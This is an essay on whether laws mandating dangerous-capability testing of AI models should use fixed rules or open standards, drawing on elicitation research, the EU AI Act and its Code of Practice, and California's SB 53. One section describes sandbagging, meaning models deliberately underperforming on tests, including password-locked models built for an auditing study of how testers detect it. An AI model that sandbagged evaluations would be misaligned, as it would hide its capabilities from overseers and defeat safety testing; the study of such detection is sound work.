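# Rules versus standards in specifying how thoroughly AI models must be tested

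## What a law can fix about the testing of an AI model

A legal command can be a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, because the lawmaker settles its content before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides what it required after looking at how someone drove. Lawmakers now face the same choice when they regulate artificial intelligence. Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, make such testing compulsory. Lawmakers who require testing also have to decide how hard the developer must try, because the same model can do badly in one test and very well in another that differs only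 in its set-up.

### What the tester chooses

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To test whether it can hack a server, someone must first write its instructions, connect it to a computer, and decide how long it may work and how often it may try again. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full capabilities for a test, and under-elicitation is testing that shows less capability than the model has. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of thousands of published evaluations, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is really a claim about a testing configuration.

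Prompts and tools are the easiest things to change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists prompts that push a model to break a task into steps, and access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. AISI cites research that found elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute. Small mistakes can lower measured performance as much as good technique raises it. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a bug that cuts off part of the task instructions. METR calls such failures "spurious", because a small fix removes them and they have nothing to do with what the model can do, and calls failures with no obvious fix "real".

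Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, one split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart, excluding runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

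Test-time compute is the computing power a model may use while it answers. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let recent models use far more tokens than testers normally allow. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million raised them by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Models differed widely around both averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The extra tokens made almost no difference on a set of software repairs and a set of medical questions. The cybersecurity results matter more for a law about dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking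 exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the results don't show where the improvement would have stopped.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and what it learns between them. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested this, by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model after each attempt whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. An examiner would not give a student this feedback, but a hacker often finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

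A tester may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. METR recommends at least enough fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and use its tools properly. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that task whether or not it could have written one. Anthropic dealt with this in its tests of Claude Opus 5 by using a "helpful-only" version to measure the model's ability to run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version still fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need, which is a much more informative result than a refusal.

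All of this takes skilled people's time. Starace notes that in one study METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, and did less tuning for the others. How much time is enough depends partly on which malicious users the tester has in mind, since AISI points out that they differ in skill and in the computing power they can afford.

### One model under two harnesses

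ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. It does not measure a dangerous capability, but it provides an unusually clear example of how the test set-up can change a score. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day the model launched. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with the "Standard harness" and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter harness".

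The Standard harness (the name is unrelated to the legal term) gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game but must decide which notes to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

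Why this matters so much is clearer from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which appeared in July and concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra point the same way:

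| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Adapter's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The adapter led by at least 35 points at every setting, and its runs cost less each time, at roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each against $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, which every one of these runs exceeded.

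ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the lower-scoring harness. It wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms, without crediting a model for the skill of the engineers who built the software around it. Some evidence supports that concern. The Decoder reported on an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A regulator, however, usually wants to know what people could do with the model once they have it. For that purpose, the adapter figure looks like the better guide, because any software developer can switch on the same OpenAI features.

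### Why a low score proves little

If ARC Prize had published only the 62.7% figure, readers could not have inferred that the same model was able to clear almost every game. A model that fails a test may lack the capability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused the task or had a broken tool.

The model may also have sandbagged, which means deliberately underperforming to conceal what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well testers can detect this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models,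 it classified two correctly.

Recovering the hidden capability was easier than identifying the sandbagging models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both, although it sometimes improved honest models as well. Demonstrations of other tasks did not help. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the result may overstate how well the method works, because a model with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being trained to. The result does suggest that a tester needs a correct solution to the dangerous task, or something close to one, to use this method.

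High scores can also mislead, for instance when a model has memorised the answers. But a genuine success shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, while a failure shows only that it didn't do the task under the conditions tested. So when a law requires testing and a developer reports finding nothing alarming, the value of that report depends on the choices described above, and the law has to deal with them in some form.

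### When the content of a command is settled

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is determined. A rule gets its content before the conduct it governs (ex ante), while a standard gets its content afterwards (ex post), when a court or regulator applies it. A requirement to test a model for 20 business days is a rule, while a requirement to test it "to the state of the art" is a standard, because a court or regulator must later decide what the state of the art required. Kaplow uses the distinction to analyse the costs of writing, following and enforcing each type of law.

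Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be as short as "Test for 20 business days", or it can run to a hundred pages, with a separate token budget for each type of task. Standards vary in the same way. "Test thoroughly" is a very simple one. A longer one could require thoroughness "appropriate to the model's likely users, the skill of plausible attackers, the cost of further testing and the time since the last comparable model". Despite this detail, a developer who reads it will not know how many days to test until somebody weighs those factors in its case.

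Much writing on AI regulation sorts commands by how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", at one end of a spectrum and specific rules, such as a prescribed protocol for capability tests, at the other. This sorting often matches Kaplow's, because a specific command tends to leave less to decide later. The two differ on the long list of factors above, which is fairly specific but still a standard in Kaplow's sense.

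Rules and standards can each govern either methods or results. "Give the model a Python interpreter" prescribes a method. A law could instead prescribe a result, such as "no outside team shall beat the developer's reported score by more than 10 points within 90 days of release". This is also a rule. The developer has to wait for outside teams' results to learn whether it complied, but its duty was fully specified from the start. If "more than 10 points" were replaced with "an unreasonable margin", the command would still govern results, but it would be a standard.

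### Two invented clauses

The two clauses below are invented. Both are short and govern testing methods, so they differ mainly in when their requirements are decided.

> Clause A (invented): Before release, the developer shall run every test in Annex 1 on the model. The developer shall allow five attempts at each task and 10 million tokens for each attempt, and shall spend at least 20 business days on the testing.

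> Clause B (invented): Before release, the developer shall test the model for dangerous capabilities, using state-of-the-art elicitation.

Real legal texts also use the phrase "state of the art", with one meaning in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and another in German law. Clause B adopts neither meaning and does not define the phrase.

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of the 100 hacking tasks in Annex 1. The developer tests the version it plans to sell, using a simple scaffold and the tokens, attempts and days that Clause A prescribes. Heron solves 22 tasks, refuses 30 and fails the rest, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Two months later, a government institute tests a version without refusals, using a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning and allowing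 50 million tokens per attempt. This version solves 64 of the tasks.

Under Clause A the developer has complied, and it can prove this with its logs. It is unclear, though, whether the budget of 10 million covers the tokens a model reads or only those it writes. McFadyen and colleagues count both, and exclude the tokens of any separate model that grades the answers, but a developer could count otherwise. It is also unclear whether the developer tested "the model" if it trained Heron for another week after the tests. A court would have to answer such questions afterwards, so even Clause A gets a little of its content ex post, though a more careful drafter could have answered both in the annex. The regulator has no argument on the most important point, because Clause A contains no term about scaffolds or refusals. The 30 refusals count as failures, and the institute's result of 64 does not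 turn a compliant test into a breach.

Under Clause B the developer would have to make the case that its testing was thorough enough. It could show that it compared several scaffolds, removed the refusals, and raised the token budget until the scores levelled off. Following METR's guidelines, it might also explain each failed run and include a declaration that the researchers know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR says another team should ideally try to prove them wrong. In 2024 METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, so a court could not simply treat the guidelines as the measure of good practice.

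Heron's developer did almost none of this, and the 30 refusals alone would be hard to defend. The institute's 64 is strong evidence against the developer, but it does not settle the case. The developer could reply that the institute's scaffold did not exist at the time of release, or that no company was then using 50 million tokens per attempt. It could also say that it chose a simple scaffold to compare Heron with older models, much as ARC Prize does. The parties would also disagree about whether to judge the developer against the practice of the best laboratory, the practice of most laboratories, or the best published practice. They might argue about fine-tuning too. Ordinary customers may be unable to fine-tune Heron, but METR would include fine-tuning because someone could steal the model or an employee could modify it.

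The two clauses can also produce the opposite results. Suppose the developer had removed the refusals, built the better scaffold itself, found the 64 within 12 days and added the safeguards. It would have a good defence under Clause B but would be in breach of Clause A, because its testing would be eight business days too short.

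## What today's laws and codes say about thoroughness

The EU's AI Act is closer to Clause B than to Clause A. Its testing duty, Article 55(1)(a), applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to make large-scale harm possible. Providers must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

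The quoted phrase has elements of both a rule and a standard. "Standardised protocols and tools" resembles a rule, because a developer could follow a published protocol. "Reflecting the state of the art" is a standard, because somebody must judge whether the protocol was still good enough when the developer used it. The two demands can conflict, since a committee usually standardises a method after experts have agreed on it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. Suppose a published protocol for hacking tests allowed 10 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found models still improving at 50 million, so a developer who followed the protocol would meet the first demand but might not meet the second. Article 55 does not rank the two demands, and it contains no number of days, tokens or attempts.

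### What a breach can cost

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers who break these duties. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This matters a good deal when the duty is open-ended, because a provider might test in good faith and still misjudge what the state of the art required. The Commission would then have to show both that the testing fell short and that the provider was at least negligent in allowing this. A provider that wrote down why it chose its scaffold and token budget would be better placed to rebut a claim of negligence.

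Some breaches will be much easier to prove because they don't depend on what counts as the state of the art. Article 101 also covers providers who supply misleading information, ignore a request for documents, or refuse the European Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a contested case could put the meaning of "state of the art" before the Court.

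### The Code's definition of the state of the art

When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The relevant code is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, written by independent experts and published on July 10, 2025. The Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the testing duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 55 still applies to a company that hasn't signed, if its model falls within the Act, but the company must demonstrate compliance another way.

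*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Because this standard exceeds best practice, a developer can't defend its testing merely by showing that most laboratories do the same. That settles one of the disputes that Heron's developer and the regulator would have had under Clause B. It is unclear whether the forefront means the best laboratory's practice or the best published method.

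The policy organisation The Future Society has tried to fill this gap. Its *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats best practice as what providers accept. Under the memo's approach, a method needs validation from a wider group of experts to go beyond best practice, for example through peer review or independent reproduction. On this view, an academic team could raise the level for every company by publishing a better way to elicit capabilities, provided the companies could feasibly adopt it. This reading of "beyond best practice" is sensible but has no legal force. The Future Society itself points out that the Act and the Code leave open what makes a practice state of the art and who decides between competing claims.

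The Code requires this level repeatedly. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and Appendix 3.2 uses the same "at least" for elicitation. It is hard to see how a developer could go beyond the forefront, so "at least" is probably meant to stop developers from treating the forefront as an upper limit.

Samwald and colleagues relax this demand a little in one of the Code's introductory recitals, where they write that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This exception is narrower than it may seem, because a simple test that finds nothing rarely rules anything out conclusively, for the reasons that make any low score hard to interpret. Other provisions help developers more in practice. The quick evaluations they run at intervals during development need not meet Appendix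 3, which governs the full assessment before release. Developers can also skip outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error, though small increases that don't materially raise the risk don't count against it.

### What Appendix 3 asks testers to do

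Under Appendix 3.2, testers must use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix's examples of what testers can adjust are test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

The appendix also sets two minimum requirements below the open-ended level. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. For example, if the scenario involves a criminal group with good programmers, the testers must get as much out of the model as that group could. They must also match the way people will probably use the model. This covers the scaffolding and tools in products the developer plans or is considering, as well as products others have built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule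 out a similar use of its own model.

The requirement to test a model at least in the ways it is expected to be used is fairly definite, because a developer knows what it intends to sell. A company about to launch a coding agent can't meet it by testing the model only in a chat window. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the test setup could matter. If those puzzles had measured a dangerous capability, OpenAI would have had difficulty defending a test without the memory features it offers its customers.

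The misuse floor is less strict than it first appears, because the developer writes the scenario. The Code requires only that scenarios be "appropriate", so a developer who imagines unskilled attackers has less to match. The chapter is more precise about attackers where it covers protecting models from theft. There, Samwald and colleagues define one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar definition for elicitation would have made the misuse floor much more like a rule, although someone would still have had to estimate what ten such people could get a model to do.

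Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the results. They must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. As an example of enough time, the appendix says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

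Unlike in Clause A, the 20 days in the Code does not by itself determine whether a developer has kept the commitment. A developer who finishes in 12 days may have kept it, and one who takes 25 may not have. The number still matters in practice, because a developer who stops after five days will probably have to explain what was unusual about its tests, while one who takes 20 will seldom have to defend the length of the testing.

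Heron's developer would do badly under the Code. Heron's 30 refusals are almost exactly the problem that Appendix 3.4 tells engineers to look for. A simple scaffold chosen for comparison with older models would also fail the expected-use floor if customers were likely to use something better. The parties could still argue over whether the developer should have allowed 50 million tokens, because the answer depends on what a plausible attacker would spend and where the forefront stood at the time. If the developer had found the 64 successes itself in 12 days, as in the other version of the story, it would have a strong case that it complied.

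The Code is stricter about what developers must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model. They must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The minimum of five is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because it is a fixed requirement rather than an example. The drafters evidently still expected some under-elicitation, because Samwald and colleagues list it among the uncertainties that a developer's safety margin must take into account.

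### A list with a general clause

Appendix 3.2 fits neither of Kaplow's categories neatly. A developer can learn something definite from its examples before testing starts, but the level the developer must reach is determined later. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, argue that legal theorists have overlooked a third form of command, which combines a list of specific items with a general clause covering others of the same kind. Their example is a law against leaving an unattended "dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle.

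The words "dog" and "cat" work like a rule. A court can't excuse someone who left a dog in a car, however sympathetic the circumstances. "Another pet" gives the court some discretion, and might well cover rabbits or hamsters. But the court can't include alligators just because they also suffer in hot cars. It has to decide whether people ordinarily keep such animals as pets, which is a question of fact, and may not consider whether protecting them would be good policy. Parchomovsky and Stein call this weak discretion. A judge applying a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" has much more freedom, and can take the driver's reasons into account.

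They claim that catalogs give people certainty with less work for lawmakers than rules do, because lawmakers don't need to foresee every case. Catalogs can also cover new cases without an amendment. Both advantages would help with elicitation, where useful techniques appear faster than legislatures can update the law. Suppose researchers invent a new way of organising a model's memory during long tasks. Appendix 3.2 does not name it, but it clearly resembles scaffolding and tools, so developers can expect a regulator to ask about it. Training a much larger model from scratch would also raise the score, but it would fall outside the catalog because the result would be a different model.

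The appendix is a looser catalog than the pet law, though, because not all of its items are mandatory. Under the Code's glossary, items that follow "including" are a required minimum, and the set may contain others. Appendix 3.2 instead introduces its techniques with "such as", so a developer who does no fine-tuning hasn't broken the commitment by that alone, provided its other techniques reach the required level. Appendix 3.4 does use "including" when it describes compute budgets and engineering support, so long runs, repeats and the fixing of refusals are part of the minimum there. That passage is closer to what Parchomovsky and Stein had in mind.

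The general clause is also more open than "another pet". A court can find out fairly easily whether people keep hamsters, but experts may disagree about whether a technique was at the forefront of research last March, and the answer may be different a year later. Appendix 3.2 is probably best described as a standard with two minimum requirements and a list of examples. Developers can tell from the list what kind of work the regulator expects, but most of the uncertainty about how much of it to do remains.

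### How the numbers left the drafts

Earlier drafts of the Code relied more on rules. The second draft proposed key performance indicators, which are specific measures for checking whether a company has kept a commitment. An industry submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called a significant portion of the commitments for the most advanced models "overly prescriptive". The document names no author, but Germany's register of lobbyists lists it among the papers of Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the German economics ministry on February 10, 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

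Microsoft's complaint about engineering hours is the most relevant to elicitation. Microsoft objected to a proposal that providers commit a specific percentage of engineering hours, because this could lock in current approaches to risk assessment and weaken the incentive to develop better ones. The argument has some force, because if a company automates the tuning of its scaffolds and does in an afternoon what used to take two weeks, a quota of hours makes the improvement look like a reduction in effort. Microsoft also had an interest in lighter duties generally. In the same document, it asked the drafters to drop six-monthly reports on its safety framework and to stop expecting companies to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models.

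The next draft, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), appeared in March 2025. It contained no KPIs and told readers not to expect any in the final version. Instead, it "sharpened the reporting Commitments". The timing is consistent with industry pressure, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft's letter or any other changed the drafters' minds.

Microsoft got part of what it wanted in the final Code. Appendix 3.4 calls for "adequate engineering budgets" but sets no percentage. Developers have to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. However, the Code kept outside evaluators and still requires developers to give them adequate access, information and time.

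Other companies' representatives were also dissatisfied. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and found its reporting duties too cumbersome. On the day the final Code came out, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed it as simpler than the first drafts and as a chance for legal certainty. It still wanted changes to testing duties that it described as very extensive but vaguely worded. Within about five months, one part of the industry had called the Code too prescriptive and another had called its testing duties too vague. Each complaint was reasonable for the version it addressed. Replacing a percentage with "adequate" gives companies more freedom but makes them less sure what they are required to do.

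### What developers have disclosed

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' disclosures about one model each with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported elicitation methods. For the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry reads "Not Mentioned".

The three companies that did report had disclosed quite different things. In the table below, "weapons" means tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

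| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute or attempts | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts in a virology test | 12 attempts in hacking tests; repeated runs in AI self-improvement tests | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; 50 retries in deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
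| Scaffolding | Hacking tests | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, machine-learning research and deception tests |
| Prompt engineering | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and hacking tests |
| Version without refusals | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | None listed |

An outsider can tell from this that the companies made some effort, but not whether any of them reached the forefront. The companies ran different tests as well as different numbers of attempts, so 12 attempts at one company's hacking exercises may be more or less demanding than 50 at another's. OpenAI's entry is the hardest to assess. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" without specifying which evaluations received which technique. Readers can't tell from that whether GPT-5 refused some of the weapons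 tasks.

The five blank entries reflect only what the companies disclosed, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing its methods. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 also came out before the Code did. Of the five developers, only xAI is on the Commission's list of signatories, and it committed to report to the AI Office, not to the public. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of who has broken the Code. Disclosure may have become more specific since then. In its later account of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic named the influence-campaign test in which it used a helpful-only version of the model.

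### American laws that start from the developer's own plan

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international technical standards and the industry's consensus best practices. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

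SB 53 does not set a level of elicitation that developers must reach. Suppose Heron's developer had published a framework promising one week of tests with a simple scaffold, and had done exactly that. Under Article 55, the European Commission could still argue that the testing was below the state of the art. Under SB 53, California's attorney general would find it much harder to object to the testing itself, although a false or misleading statement about the results would be a separate breach. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach.

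In Kaplow's terms, a developer under SB 53 can write its own rule. If it promises 20 business days and 10 million tokens in its framework, the content of its duty is settled before testing begins, and the attorney general can check the logs against it. But the developer has no incentive to be this specific. A promise of "appropriate elicitation" is safer for the company because it is harder to break, and a court asked to enforce it would find little in the statute to help it decide what was appropriate.

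## Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards, applied to testing duties

Article 55, the Code and SB 53 all leave open what adequate testing means. A legislature or agency could decide this once for every developer. Otherwise each developer has to decide it for its own model, and a regulator may have to decide it again when it checks compliance. Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by the cost of making these decisions and how often people have to repeat them.

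### Why frequency matters

Rules usually take more work to write than standards. To write Clause A, someone has to find out how scores respond to extra tokens and attempts, pick a number for each, and get everyone involved to agree. They also have to provide for cases that may never come up, such as a kind of model that no company ends up building. Writing Clause B requires none of these steps.

Standards take more work to follow and enforce. A developer under Clause A can look up the required number of attempts in a minute. Under Clause B, it has to ask its lawyers and evaluation staff what a regulator would probably expect. If the regulator later challenges the tests, both sides have to investigate what the state of the art was at the time. The next developer then has to do much of the same work for its own model.

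Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the lawmaker wanted when they can learn cheaply what the law requires. The more it costs to find out, the more people will guess instead. So a mediocre rule that everybody knows can produce better conduct than a standard that a court would later interpret perfectly, because the court's interpretation comes after people have already acted.

The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends mostly on how often people do the thing the law governs. Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, but people save money every time they apply it. Millions of people drive every day, so it makes sense to set the speed limit in advance. If something happens once in ten years, it is usually cheaper to wait and investigate the case when it occurs.

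### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose developers carry out 30 major model tests a year, for example three at each of ten companies. Each edition of a rule costs €4 million to write, and applying it costs €0.1 million per test. Under a standard, each test requires €0.3 million of advice and carries a 10% chance of proceedings that cost the two sides €2 million in total. The expected cost of applying the standard is therefore €0.5 million per test, including €0.2 million for proceedings. These figures exclude the cost of the testing itself, on the assumption that it is the same under a rule as under a standard.

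| Form of the duty | Writing (€ million a year) | Applying it to 30 tests (€ million a year) | Total (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, one edition a year | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Rule, three editions a year | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Standard | 0 | 15 | 15 |

With one edition a year, the rule costs less than half as much as the standard, but with three, they cost the same.

If there are *N* tests and *E* editions a year, the rule costs €(4*E* + 0.1*N*) million and the standard costs €0.5*N* million. These are equal when *N* = 10*E*, so each edition has to cover ten tests before it pays for itself. With one edition and ten tests a year, for example, both would cost €5 million. The number of tests per edition therefore matters more than the number of tests per year, and the case for a rule depends heavily on how often changes in the technology require a new edition.

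The result is less sensitive to litigation. A 10% chance of proceedings means three sets a year, which may be too many for a new area of law. Even with no proceedings, the standard would cost €9 million, compared with €7 million for a rule with one edition. But each edition would then have to cover 20 tests to pay for itself.

### The cost of a badly fitting rule

So far the example assumes that the rule and the standard lead to equally good testing. The usual objection to rules is that they don't fit the cases they govern. A rule is overinclusive if it prohibits harmless conduct, and underinclusive if it allows harmful conduct. A speed limit of 100 km/h prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road, but allows someone to drive at 95 in thick fog.

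Calling rules crude, Kaplow argues, confuses when a law's content is set with how detailed it is. People who make this objection are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. But a rule could set a speed limit that varies with fog, darkness and traffic, and a court applying the standard "drive with reasonable care" could consider only the driver's speed. If a rule and a standard draw the same distinctions, they can fit the circumstances equally well.

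Much of the problem with Clause A in the Heron case is therefore that it is too short. It did not cover Heron's 30 refusals because its annex had no term about refusals. A longer annex could have required testing a version of the model that did not refuse, with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning. Clause A would still have been a rule, and Heron's developer would have broken it.

Some of the bad fit does come from settling the content early, and more drafting can't fix it. An annex can't require a scaffold that nobody has invented yet, but a regulator who applies a standard a year later can take that scaffold into account.

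Including the cost of the rule's bad fit changes the worked example considerably. With one edition and 30 tests, the rule saves €8 million a year. That saving disappears if, in eight of the 30 tests, the rule forces the developer to spend €1 million each on useless extra work or delays. It also disappears if, once every ten years, the prescribed tests miss a dangerous model that testing under the standard would have caught, and the model does €80 million of damage, which is far less than one serious cyberattack can cost.

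Running more tests does not solve this problem, because it spreads out the cost of writing the rule, but the cost of bad fit recurs with every test. If bad fit costs an average of €0.2 million per test, each edition of the rule must cover 20 tests instead of ten to pay for itself. At €0.4 million or more, the rule never pays for itself, even with a thousand tests a year. Only the *extra* cost of bad fit under the rule counts here, because regulators also make mistakes when they apply standards.

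### Clear, usable and right

Nine years before Kaplow's article, Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divided the precision of a rule into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it to their own situation without much effort, and congruent if it leads to the conduct the lawmaker wants. Diver uses "rule" for any formula in which an agency expresses its policy, so his examples include what Kaplow calls standards.

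Diver illustrates this with the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver offers three ways to word this requirement. The testing clauses in the table below are invented to match them.

| Diver's pilot clause | Matching testing clause (invented) | Main strength | Main weakness |
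|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday | Test for 20 business days | Clear and easy to apply | Often gives the wrong answer |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Test to the state of the art | Close to the lawmaker's aim | People read it differently |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight and other measurements match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables | Follow tables that set tokens, tools and attempts for each kind of model and task | Objective, and possibly accurate | Hard to apply |

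Exceptions are hard to define well. A lawmaker could let especially fit pilots fly past 60, but would then have to define "fit". Diver points out that "reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but tests the wrong thing. A waiver from the 20 days of testing would have the same problem. "Low-risk models" is vague, while "models that cost less than €50 million to train" is clear but might exempt a small model that is very good at biology.

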